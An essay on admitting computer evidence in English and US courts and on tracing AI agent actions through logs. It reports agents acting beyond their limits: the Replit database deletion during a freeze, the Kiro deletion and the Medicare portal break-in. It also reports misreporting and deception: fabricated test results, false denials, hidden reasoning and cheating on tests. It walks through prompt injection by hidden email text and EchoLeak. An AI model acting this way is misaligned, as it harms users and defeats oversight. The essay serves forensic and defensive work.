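Criminal cases that rely on computer records became easier to bring in England in 2000, when section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 ceased to apply. Under that section, a computer-produced document was inadmissible unless the party relying on it showed that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use of the computer had made it inaccurate. That party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document's contents.

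The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing section 69 in 1997, and Parliament did so in 1999 without enacting a replacement. Courts fell back on an older common-law presumption that mechanical devices such as traffic lights were working unless there is evidence that they were not. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums up the result as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise. If a defendant produces evidence that the software may have been faulty, the party relying on it must then show that it was working.

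There was a reasonable case for repeal. Section 69 required proof about every computer, even those nobody doubted, and did nothing about data-entry mistakes, which the Law Commission considered the most common source of error. Weak proof could also satisfy it. The House of Lords had accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills were working. In a 1997 drunk-driving case, the same court admitted a breath-test printout although the machine's clock was about an hour wrong, because the clock had no effect on the alcohol reading. That decision was surely right, but Lord Hoffmann added that nobody needed expertise in electronics to know whether a computer was working properly.

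Horizon is a good counterexample to Lord Hoffmann's view. It handled millions of transactions correctly, and clerks usually could not see its errors. Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* argues that rebutting the presumption presents defendants with "insuperable and costly problems". The evidence of faults was in Fujitsu's error logs, and a defendant who did not know which fault to ask about could not easily get those logs. Jo Hamilton, a sub-postmaster whose conviction the Court of Appeal quashed, told Computer Weekly that the prosecution should have to prove the computer was working.

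A system's general reliability is a poor guide to the records that reach court. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 10,000 branches. In one year, theft causes a serious shortfall at 50 of them, and a software fault creates a false one at 20 others. An engineer could truthfully testify that the accounts are free of serious software error at 99.8% of branches. But the company investigates only the 70 branches with shortfalls, and the computer is wrong at 20 of those, or about 29%. The same selection happens with cars, because investigators generally examine a car's logs only after a crash.

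Bringing back section 69 might not have saved many sub-postmasters. For years after its repeal, Fujitsu employees kept signing witness statements, in nearly the section's own words, that the system had been operating properly. The old wording also suits newer software poorly. Probable Futures, a group of academics who responded to the ministry, consider both section 69 and the presumption outdated for systems whose outputs are probabilities. A face-recognition program can work as its makers intended and still pick out the wrong person, so proof that it was "operating properly" would do little to show that it had identified the right one.

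### The government's review

The ministry took evidence on the presumption from January to April 2025 and promised a response "in due course". It proposed to reform the rules only for evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and not for evidence that a device merely captures, such as photographs, text messages and breathalyzer readouts.

That line would be hard to draw in data from a crashed car. The same download could contain a pedal position, which looks like something the car captured, and a software inference, such as the Philadelphia Ford's mistaken entry of "no vehicle".

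In March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed abolishing the presumption through an amendment in the House of Lords, then withdrew it. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) reproduces the exchange. Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for the sub-postmasters for years, said a meeting with the minister had given him the impression that she would act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases, rather than legislation. He thought that might be right, but asked whether the civil rules would change too.

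Civil cases also need attention. In 2007, Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Bridlington, lost a case over a shortfall of about £25,000. He had no lawyer at the trial, and the court ordered him to pay the Post Office's legal costs of about £321,000, which bankrupted him.

### The American rules

US federal courts have no general presumption that computers work, but they admit machine records easily. Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9) allows a party to authenticate a record with evidence that describes a process or system and shows that it "produces an accurate result". Despite that wording, the party needs only enough evidence for a jury to find the record authentic. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a Texas Law Review essay, discusses the criticism that the rule conflates authentication with reliability, and reports an official memo's warning that abolishing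 the rule could have unintended consequences for simple machine evidence.

Two further rules, in force since December 2017, let a written certificate from a qualified person replace a live witness. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates, and Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device, usually proved by matching checksums. For a forensic copy of a car's memory chip, a 902(14) certificate can establish that the copy matches the chip, and a 902(13) certificate can describe how the car produced the data. The other side can still argue that the pedal sensor was broken. Neither certificate shows that the party offering the data has handed over everything it had, which is mostly a matter for pretrial disclosure.

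The committee of judges and lawyers that drafts these rules has tried to address reliability separately. Its proposed Rule 707 would apply the standards for expert testimony to machine output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it, even when no expert testifies. In May 2025 the committee voted 8–1 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

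Public comments were mixed, and many people found "machine-generated" too broad. In its May report, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) declined to advance the rule and set out a narrower draft. The draft covers only artificial intelligence, requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. The accompanying note touches on completeness by directing courts to look at what records a system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce the output.

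Even if the committee adopted that draft, it probably wouldn't cover most crash data. The draft's definition of AI requires a prediction or recommendation, and a recorded speed involves neither. The Ford driver monitor's classification of a gaze as "windshield" comes closer, but the rule might not cover that either, because a passenger could testify to where a driver was looking without being an expert.

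LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association considers Rule 707 redundant because the existing rules on experts already cover sophisticated computer analysis. Those rules clearly apply when an expert relies on the software, but it is less clear that they apply when a witness just pressed a button and reads out the answer. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor, would treat that answer as hearsay, like a remark by an absent person, and admit it only under similar conditions, according to the summary in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). The federal rules committee doubts that hearsay law applies, because hearsay law's remedy is to cross-examine the speaker and nobody can cross-examine a program.

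Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version of the proposed rule was more than three years from becoming law. The committee arranged to hear from technical experts in the fall, but Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

### Disclosure before the presumption applies

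Some critics of the English presumption would keep it but require disclosure first. *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020), from London's Institute of Advanced Legal Studies, sets out proposals that the ministry had requested. Anyone relying on a system's records would first hand over its list of known errors, its history of software changes, and its logs of who had access. If those documents show a well-run system and no fault that bears on the disputed entry, the court would presume that the record is reliable. If they are missing or reveal a relevant fault, the party would have to prove that the record is right.

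A sub-postmaster with Fujitsu's error list could have looked for a bug that matched the shortfall, and the access logs could have exposed the remote changes. The three documents are less useful for showing whether the record is complete. For that, a court would also want a list of everything the system stores and how long it keeps each item, because a defendant can't ask for a record they don't know exists.

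The main objection to making prosecutors prove that every device was working is the burden on routine cases. English courts deal with huge numbers of driving offences, and the ministry warned that such a requirement could slow cases down, according to the Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*.

Much of that burden is avoidable. The March amendment would have admitted computer evidence without further proof if nobody challenged it, or if the court thought nobody reasonably could. The documents also describe a system rather than a single case, so a manufacturer could prepare one file for each model and software version and use it in thousands of prosecutions. Kelman and Christie, in *Recommendations to government*, call their own reform proposal proportionate and say it would fund itself. Lord Arbuthnot said that France, Germany and India were all stricter about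 computer evidence and that their criminal courts had not "ground to a halt". India is not the best example because it has tens of millions of pending cases, although that backlog has many other causes.

The reply is weaker for small organizations. A bank or a carmaker should already have an error list and a change history, and a court could fairly be suspicious if either were missing. A corner shop that bought its till software from a company that has since closed may have neither. A large system's list may contain thousands of errors, nearly all irrelevant, and a defendant with a good lawyer could use it to delay a sound case. Judges would need the power to limit disclosure to errors that could plausibly have affected the disputed entry.

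Disclosure also depends on honesty. In 2013, a barrister warned the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer had given expert evidence without mentioning bugs he knew about. Defendants did not learn of the warning for years. But a fixed list of documents makes concealment riskier. A company required to produce its error log must hand it over, explain why it has none, or lie to the court about a specific document its engineers use every day.

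## Tracing an AI agent's action back to a person or to the agent

A person and an AI agent may send identical commands through the same account, whereas in a car, a sensor on the accelerator pedal can often distinguish the driver's command from the software's. To find out whether the person or the agent deleted a database or sent a payment, an investigator has to work backward from the damage through records that several companies may hold.

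| Step | Record needed | How the trail can break |
|---|---|---|
| Find the effect | The affected system's log of what changed and when | The deletion removed the log too |
| Find the account | The account or access key behind the request | Several people and programs share the account, or the request needed none |
| Find the session | The particular login or connection, and what credentials the agent held | The agent worked in a browser where the person was already logged in |
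| Find the tool call | The agent software's record of the request and its result | The agent wrote a script that acted hours later |
| Find the model output | The full output that contained the tool call | The operator kept only a summary |
| Find the instruction | Everything the model had received, including emails and web pages | Only the user's own messages survive |
| Find any approval event | What the person saw, what they permitted and when | The log marks an action "approved" because of a setting, although nobody saw it |

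Suppose a company discovers that $18,400 has gone to a fraudster. The bank's records show that the order came from the bookkeeper's account at 2:07 p.m. That account had two sessions open, one on the bookkeeper's laptop and one belonging to an agent with an access key. The payment carries the agent's session number, and the agent's log contains a matching tool call. The bookkeeper had told the agent to pay that week's invoices. One invoice had arrived in an email that contained instructions, in white text on a white background, for any AI system reading it to use different bank details. The bookkeeper then clicked "approve" on a screen that showed the supplier's name and the amount but not the account number.

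The agent therefore sent the payment, and an outsider's text determined where the money went. The bookkeeper had approved paying a supplier, not a fraudster. An investigator who checked only the account name would have blamed the bookkeeper for all of it.

The trace would be much harder if the agent had been operating the bookkeeper's own browser, because the bank would have recorded only one session and could not have told the agent from the bookkeeper. The investigator would have to search the agent's log for a tool call with the same amount, payee and time. A match would be strong evidence that the agent sent the payment. Finding no match would point to the bookkeeper only if the log was complete. A record of physical keystrokes and mouse clicks could also help, but few employers keep one and many employees would object.

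*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers record how an agent gained access to each tool. The agent may have needed no credentials, used the user's or the developer's, or created its own account. Giving every agent a separate account would prevent much of the confusion between its actions and a person's, though a person who can log in to that account could still act under the agent's name.

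### Where an action can come from

Finding the tool call shows that the agent sent the command, but the idea may have come from somewhere else.

| Source | Example | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's instruction | The user asks the agent to delete a test database, and it does | The user's message specifies the action |
| The deployer's standing instruction | The company running the agent tells it to delete old records every night | The action matches the standing instruction, and the user never mentioned it |
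| Text planted by an outsider | An email tells the agent to change a payee's bank details | The agent's outputs change after it reads the email |
| Another agent | A planning agent assigns the deletion to a second agent | A message between the two, from which the trace has to continue |
| The agent's own choice of means | The user asks for a bug fix, and the agent deletes and rebuilds the database | The instructions set a goal, and none of them specified the method |
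| A software fault | A payment program loses its connection and repeats an order | One tool call and two payments |

An agent's action often has more than one source. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris asked an agent to connect to his desktop computer, then walked away and forgot about it. The agent then changed the system and left the computer unusable. The connection traces back to Shlegeris's instruction, but the agent itself chose to make the changes.

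An investigator can usually attribute an action to the agent's own choice only by ruling out the other sources, which requires all the text the model received. If the bookkeeper's mail program had deleted the fraudster's email, the changed bank details would have looked like something the model made up.

### How far a person was involved

The person's involvement in an action falls into one of four grades:

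- **Typed it.** The person specified the action, and the agent carried it out.
- **Approved it.** The agent proposed the action, and the person permitted it.
- **Allowed it in advance.** The person gave the agent permission to take actions of that kind without asking.
- **Knew nothing of it.** The person neither saw the action nor permitted anything like it.

These grades apply to single actions, not whole sessions. Shlegeris typed the request to connect. He had also set up the agent to run commands on its own, so he had allowed the later changes in advance, at least in the sense that nothing in his setup would have stopped them.

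A hurried approval is the hardest grade to interpret. Suppose an engineer clicks "approve" 1.5 seconds after a 60-word request appears. At 240 words a minute, reading it would take 15 seconds, so the engineer almost certainly did not read it all. The engineer was arguably still in control, because refusing would have stopped the action. Excusing careless approvals would also reward people for not reading requests.

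But that argument is mostly about blame. The agent composed the command, and the engineer approved it. A hurried approval is good evidence that a person permitted an action but poor evidence that they chose it. The engineer is in much the same position as a driver using Level 2 automation who has stopped watching the road.

How much responsibility an engineer should bear for approving an agent's action depends on how often the software requests approval and how well it describes the action. If it asks twice a day, in plain words, an engineer who approves a request without reading it is at fault. If it asks 200 times a day and 199 of the requests are harmless, the designers should have expected people to stop reading. If a request said "remove unused files" but the command would delete the customer database, the approval did not cover the deletion, however carefully the engineer considered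 the request.

Response time is also an imperfect sign of attention. An experienced engineer can recognize a familiar one-line command almost instantly, and a ten-minute delay may only mean the engineer was away.

### Why the agent did it

Knowing where an action came from and how the person was involved doesn't explain what caused it. Ezell and colleagues adapt methods that accident investigators use to analyze human error, in which investigators treat an incident as the result of a chain of causes. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups.

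| Factors | What they cover | Records that bear on them in particular |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and feedback, training methods, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), and scaffolding, the code that connects the model to users and tools | System prompts, scaffolding logs, technical documentation, histories of changes |
| Contextual | How the user defined the task, which tools the agent had, and what information it met | User prompts, web pages and other outside text, and each tool's version, permissions, state and errors |
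| Cognitive | Failures to notice an input, understand it, decide well or carry out the decision | No separate record |

The model's written reasoning, its outputs and actions, and details such as timestamps help investigators with all of these factors. Cognitive errors have no record of their own, so investigators have to infer them from what the agent wrote and did. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe visible flaws in behavior, without assuming that an agent thinks like a person.

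The paper applies its framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Researchers showed that a malicious email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private data, and Microsoft fixed the problem. The system factor was the scaffolding, the software around the model, which allowed the instructions to reach the model and private data to leave the system. The contextual factor was an inbox to which anyone could send text. The cognitive error is unknown, because Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or may have distinguished them and complied anyway. Each error calls for a different repair, and investigators would need the model's inputs and reasoning to determine which one occurred.

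That example uses only public information, so it illustrates the framework without testing whether full logs would establish the cause. The framework also gives little guidance on human involvement. Its list of records includes the permissions a user gave the agent but not approval events, so an investigator could follow it and still not know whether anyone had approved the action.

### The Replit deletion

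In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent. After nine days, he reported that the agent had deleted his live database during a "code and action freeze", when it was not supposed to change anything. According to Fortune (2025), the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

In a reply that SFist (2025) reproduces, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the agent "deleted data from the production database" and that this should never be possible. He offered a refund and announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones.

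The two sides' accounts differ more on how serious the failure was. Lemkin presented it as an agent going rogue. An article based on an interview with Masad, quoted in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, describes the episode as "not a catastrophic software failure". According to the article, Replit recovered the data, and the wider risk is that people who build software by instructing an AI overestimate what it can do.

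The published facts are enough to show that the agent itself chose deletion as a way to do its task. Lemkin had given it access to the database but had repeatedly told it not to make changes. The command went through, so the freeze was evidently only an instruction. Blocking the command at the database would have protected Lemkin whether or not the agent followed instructions, so Replit's decision to separate the databases was the right kind of fix.

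### The Kiro outage

The dispute over an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, is less settled. The Financial Times' *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (February 20, 2026) reported on an interruption in mid-December 2025. According to The Decoder's summary, four people familiar with the matter said engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers used. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees also described an earlier outage involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. A senior employee said engineers had let the agent work without intervening.

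In a published rebuttal, Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and no customers contacted the company about it. Amazon called the report of a second AWS event "entirely false".

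The two accounts of the December outage mostly cover different things. The newspaper's sources described what made the change, while Amazon explained why the change was possible and did not deny in its rebuttal that Kiro made it. Excessive permissions can explain why a deletion succeeded, but not why it was attempted. An engineer with the same permissions could also have deleted the environment, but might well have looked for a less drastic repair. "Not AI" is too strong, because both the permissions and the agent's choice were probably necessary for this outage.

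A record of an approval would show how far the engineers were involved. An AWS spokesperson said that Kiro by default "requests authorization before taking any action", according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*. Unless that setting failed, somebody either approved the deletion or allowed it in advance by switching the setting off. The senior employee's remark suggests that the setting was off, but Amazon's internal report on the cause has never been made public, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

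Amazon's response included mandatory peer review before anyone gets access to live systems. This is a sensible precaution against careless people and agents, and it would also leave a record of who approved what.

A similar argument followed in March 2026 about outages at Amazon's shopping site. According to Fortune (2026), internal documents first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but someone removed the reference before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon said that only one of them involved AI tools, and that its cause was a user error that the company's systems had allowed to spread. Without the evidence behind both versions of the documents, outsiders can't tell whether the edit corrected a mistake or removed an embarrassing finding.

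### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs much of the aftermath from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) adds some of the September dates.

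| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent gets into the portal (still June 18 in the United States) |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team documents the breach internally |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an inbox for tip-offs from the public |
| September 11 | Agency staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
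| September 15 | The agency confirms the vulnerability and notifies Australia's cyber intelligence agency |
| September 22 | The agency first asks OpenAI for details |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public |
| September 29 | OpenAI publishes an apology |
| November 23 | The government releases almost 100 pages of correspondence |

The usual trace fails here at the second step, because the agent needed no account or password. Services Australia learned about the breach from OpenAI, which had found it by working in the opposite direction, from the agent's records to the damage. OpenAI was reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs after some of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July. If OpenAI had not kept and reviewed those records, Services Australia might never have known that an AI agent was responsible.

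OpenAI took 29 days to notify the agency after documenting the breach. According to Bot Mutiny, the company said it had wanted to finish investigating and give a detailed account, and accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner. A full trace takes time, but the agency didn't need one to start preserving its own logs, and ordinary server logs may not last three months.

The agent's task was to research medical spending, and it turned to the portal after trying and failing to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. This sequence makes a random software fault unlikely and suggests that the agent itself chose how to get the data. Nothing in the published record suggests that a person approved the access or knew of it at the time. The main system factor was clearly a lack of safeguards. OpenAI said that the model was for internal use and did not have the protections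 on its public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

On September 10, OpenAI told the agency by email that the model was able to "create and read back a small test file on the server", and that it had found no evidence that the model reached patient records or deleted anything. Two weeks later, Albanese said the agent had written files to an internal server. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) pointed out the same day that OpenAI's published account did not corroborate this. The public accounts seemed to conflict, but both sides already knew of at least one file from the email.

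In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for its models' unauthorized access to government websites and for its handling of the response.

### Asking the agent

An agent's own explanation of why it did something is weak evidence. The Replit agent wrote that it had "panicked" and called its actions a "catastrophic failure of judgment". A language model generates an explanation as it does any other text, by producing a likely continuation of the conversation, and a dramatic apology is a likely continuation of an angry accusation. If the session's log is still among its inputs, the model may list its commands correctly, but it has no separate memory of why it issued them.

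The Replit agent also fabricated test results and incorrectly said that nobody could restore the database, according to the AI Incident Database. OpenAI has reported a case in which an agent falsely denied what it had done. An agent's statement can help an investigator decide where to look, but the investigator has to confirm it against the tool calls.

Reasoning the model wrote before acting is better evidence, because it was not a response to an accusation. Ezell and colleagues cite 2025 OpenAI research in which a model's written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on a test. The same research found that penalizing models for such reasoning during training could teach them to hide it while still misbehaving.

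Written reasoning can also leave out what influenced the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with hints to the answer, then examined the cases where a hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39%. Newer models may have different rates. If the bookkeeper's agent had written that it was changing the bank details because of instructions in the email, that would be good evidence that the email mattered. If it had not mentioned the email, the investigator should not conclude that the email had no effect.

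### Running the model again

Replaying the incident may not reproduce what the agent did, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. At each step the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A different word early on can lead to a different tool call, which can return a different result and change the rest of the session.

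Rerunning a model with the deliberate randomness removed may still not reproduce its original answer. In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab ran the same prompt through a model 1,000 times, using the setting that always picks the most likely word, and got 80 different answers. The computer had grouped the request with varying numbers of other requests, which slightly changed the rounding in its arithmetic. The researchers could make all 1,000 answers identical by rewriting the software, but a system involved in an incident would usually have been running ordinary software.

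To replay the incident, the investigator also needs the exact model version, its settings, and the scaffolding code. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made it noticeably more flattering, and OpenAI could not readily identify which of its changes was responsible. If such an update happened between the incident and the replay, the replay would test a different system. The replay must also supply the results the tools originally returned, because an agent that deleted a database will behave differently if the database is already gone.

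Rare actions are also hard to reproduce. Suppose an agent deletes the database in one of every 200 runs of a task. If an investigator repeats the task 100 times, there is about a 61% chance that the deletion never happens. The investigator would need about 600 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully report that its engineers had failed to reproduce the problem in 100 attempts, but this would be only weak evidence that the agent had not deleted the database.

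Replays are more useful for comparing causes. The investigator in the bookkeeper's case could run the agent 100 times with the fraudulent email and 100 times with the hidden text removed. If the agent changed the bank details in 45 of the first set and none of the second, the hidden text would be the likely reason. The investigator would still need the original log to establish that the agent sent the payment. If only the developer can run the model, investigators would need the developer's help with the test, which is why Ezell and colleagues want developers to set up secure access for investigators in advance.

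## What an AI agent's log needs to contain

The gaps that hampered car investigators are a good guide to what an agent's log should contain, because most have close equivalents in software.

| Field | Question it answers | Car case that shows the need |
|---|---|---|
| Time and clock | When did this happen, by which clock, and how far off could it be? | The police and the car's own module put the Philadelphia crash about four minutes apart |
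| Person, agent and deployer, each with its own identity | Who or what acted, and for whom? | A car's recorder may not reveal that an added device was steering |
| Delegated authority | What had the person allowed, and until when? | Autopilot was steering at Key Largo in an area that the car's map marked as restricted |
| Mode, and who last changed it | Was the agent suggesting, asking first or acting alone? | Ford's telematics recorded mode changes in San Antonio but not who made them |
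| Model and configuration version | Which software was running? | The Toyota in the Louisiana crash was using a third-party version of openpilot |
| Inputs, each with its origin | What did the model receive, and who wrote it? | The Philadelphia Ford logged "no vehicle" while its camera image showed one |
| Tool call requested, executed and returned | Did the action happen, and what came back? | The same Ford logged a request for a collision warning, but not whether the driver got one |
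| Approval, with what the screen showed | What did the person agree to? | The driver monitor estimated where the driver's eyes pointed, not what she was looking at |
| Refusals, blocked actions and faults | What failed, and what did the safeguards stop? | The NTSB's H-26-3 asks for refused activations, since a driver may wrongly believe a system is on |

The software around the model should write these entries, because a model that kept its own log could make the same mistakes as one questioned after the incident.

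Mismatched clocks are a bigger problem for agents than for cars because one action can involve several companies' computers. If the agent's clock runs two seconds ahead of the bank's, a tool call can appear to come after the payment it caused. Numbering the entries establishes their order only within a single log. A draft international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), would require a system's documentation to explain and justify the accuracy of its timestamps.

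The deployer is the organization that runs the agent. This organization may be neither the user's employer nor the model's developer. If one agent hands work to another, each entry also needs to identify the agent that assigned the work.

The record of delegated authority should include limits, such as "may pay approved suppliers up to $5,000 until Friday", because an account's permissions often allow far more than its owner meant the agent to do. Amazon blamed the Kiro outage on misconfigured access controls. A record of what the engineers had intended to allow would help outsiders judge that explanation.

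The log needs to record who or what made each mode change, because the person may not be the only one who can make it. An agent that can edit its own settings file might switch itself from asking for approval to acting without it.

To identify the software that was running, the log needs the name of the model that the agent requested, the name of the model that responded, and the versions of the system prompt, the tools and the approval rules. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common names for the fields in software logs, has separate fields for the two model names in its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*.

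Each input needs a label showing whether it came from the user, the deployer, a tool, another agent or the model's own earlier output. For a tool result, the label should identify the particular email or web page and its author. The bookkeeper's employer could not have used an entry reading "returned by the mail program" to identify which message carried the fraudster's instructions.

Separate log entries for each stage of a tool call let an investigator recognize some faults quickly. A request with no execution was blocked or lost, and one request with two executions suggests a repeated order. Ezell and colleagues also propose recording the tool's state before and after the call, such as the contents of a shopping cart.

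An approval entry should include who approved the action, the exact text on the screen, when it appeared and when the person clicked. If a rule approved the action automatically, the entry should identify the rule and whoever set it.

An agent's log needs to include refused and blocked actions, which developers can easily leave out because nothing came of them. Failed attempts can show how the agent arrived at the one that worked. In the Medicare case, the agent's earlier failure to get data from another agency helps explain why it tried the portal.

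### One deletion, three stories

Suppose a company loses the table of customer orders from the live database its shop depends on. An engineer had been working with a coding agent in a terminal where either could run commands under the engineer's account. In this invented log, the third column shows what an ordinary log might record, and the last column adds the origin, approval and initiator.

| Line | Time | Ordinary entry | Added fields |
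|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02 | Session opened | Initiator: engineer |
| 2 | 14:02 | Input: "The order tests are failing. Please fix them." | Origin: engineer, typed |
| 3 | 14:03 | Support ticket 311 opened | Initiator: agent |
| 4 | 14:03 | Input: "Delete the orders table and rebuild it." | Origin: the agent's own plan |
| 5 | 14:04 | Command submitted: delete orders table, production database | Initiator: agent |
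| 6 | 14:04 | Approval check passed | Approval: automatic, under a rule for all database commands that the engineer set nine days earlier. Nothing displayed |
| 7 | 14:04 | Command executed, 48,211 rows deleted | Initiator: agent |
| 8 | 14:06 | Session closed | Initiator: engineer |

The agent's plan appears as an input in line 4 because the software feeds the model's earlier output back to it at each step.

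With only the ordinary entries, three stories fit equally well:

1. The engineer typed line 4 as an instruction, then lost patience and ran the command by hand.
2. An outsider had planted line 4 in the support ticket. The agent obeyed it, and the engineer clicked "approve".
3. The agent wrote line 4 as its own plan, and a standing rule let the command through without anyone seeing it.

The added fields rule out the first two stories, and all three are necessary. Without the origin, a reader couldn't rule out that the idea came from the ticket; without the approval details, that the engineer saw the request and clicked to approve it; and without the initiator, that the engineer read the agent's plan and typed the command.

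More precise timestamps would help only a little. If the approval came five milliseconds after the command, nobody could have clicked that quickly, but the engineer could still have typed the command.

The full log doesn't clear the engineer, who allowed the deletion in advance by setting such a broad rule. An employer could reasonably ask why the rule covered the production database. The log also doesn't explain why the agent chose to delete the table.

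### What to keep, and for how long

The newer UN rules for automated cars combine a running list of events with detailed data around a trigger, and the same division would also work for agents. A small event record would hold the fields above for every action, with references to long texts instead of the full text. A full record would hold everything the model received and produced. The company would delete the full record after a few weeks unless a trigger locked it. Sensible triggers include a mass deletion, a large payment, a blocked action or a complaint.

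Harm from an AI agent often goes unnoticed for much longer than harm from a car. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* suggests keeping debugging logs for 7 to 14 days, operational logs for 30 to 90 days and compliance logs for one to seven years. OpenAI warned Services Australia 83 days after its agent got into the Medicare portal. If the agency had kept its server logs for 30 days, the relevant ones would have been deleted weeks before the warning, while a 90-day period would have left it one week to save them.

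Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep logs for a default period, extend it when an incident needs investigating, and set longer periods for agents that do risky work such as handling money. They also note that OpenAI and Anthropic offer some customers "zero data retention", under which the developer normally stores nothing. Those customers may have the only log of what the agent did.

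Storage is cheap. Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions*, which describes the logs of an agent that investigates faults in cloud systems, includes a sample model call with 29,828 tokens (fragments of words) of input and 871 of output. A company that runs 200 agent sessions a day, each with 40 calls of that size, would make 8,000 calls a day. At four bytes a token, each call would take up about 123 KB. The table also uses assumed values of three 1 KB event entries per call, 200 KB for a screenshot, and 2,000 new tokens per call, because most of a call's input repeats earlier text.

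| What the company keeps | Per day | Over 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| Event record only | 24 MB | 4.3 GB |
| Event record, plus each new piece of text once | 88 MB | 16 GB |
| Event record, plus the full text of every call | 1.0 GB | 181 GB |
| All of that, plus a screenshot for every call | 2.6 GB | 469 GB |

At an assumed 3 cents per gigabyte per month, storing the largest of these archives would cost about $14 a month. Services that index logs for fast searching charge much more, and building the log takes engineers' time, but the price of storage is not a good reason to go without a log.

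A log that saves each piece of text only once also has to record any changes the agent's software makes when it shortens or summarizes earlier text to fit the model's limits. Otherwise, nobody can reconstruct what the model received at a given step.

Passwords and access keys don't belong in either record, since a key's identifier is enough to show which one the agent used. AWS advises removing personal data before the log is stored, because otherwise everyone who later opens the log sees it. But removing it can destroy evidence. A filter that replaced every bank account number with "REDACTED" would have hidden the fraud in the bookkeeper's case. It would be better to replace each number with a consistent label, such as "account A" or "account B", and keep the list matching labels to numbers somewhere else.

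The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests keeping a hash (a checksum of the text) of any prompt that is too sensitive to store in full. An investigator can use the hash to confirm that a surviving email is the one the model received, but not to recover a deleted email. Hashing also protects short texts poorly, because a thief can hash likely guesses and look for a match.

### The EU's logging duties

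The EU's AI Act requires logs only from systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, education or migration. Most coding agents and bookkeeping assistants probably fall outside that class, so the Act would not have required a log in most of the agent cases described so far.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) lists three purposes for those records: detecting risks, monitoring the system after it goes on sale, and helping deployers oversee its use. The provider (Article 19) and the deployer (Article 26(6)) must each keep the logs under its own control for at least six months, so an investigator may need to get logs from both.

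Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The deadline is 10 days for a death and two days for the most widespread harms or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Before telling the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause.

None of these articles generally requires a log to show whether a person or the system took an action. The Act's closest rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, and requires the log to identify the people who verified the results.

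CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft European standard intended to support Article 12, has the same limitation. It defines traceability as being able to check that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The agent in the invented deletion might pass both checks even if nobody knew who had approved the command. The draft is better on retention, because if harm is irreversible, the provider would have to keep logs until someone could identify the harm and attribute it.

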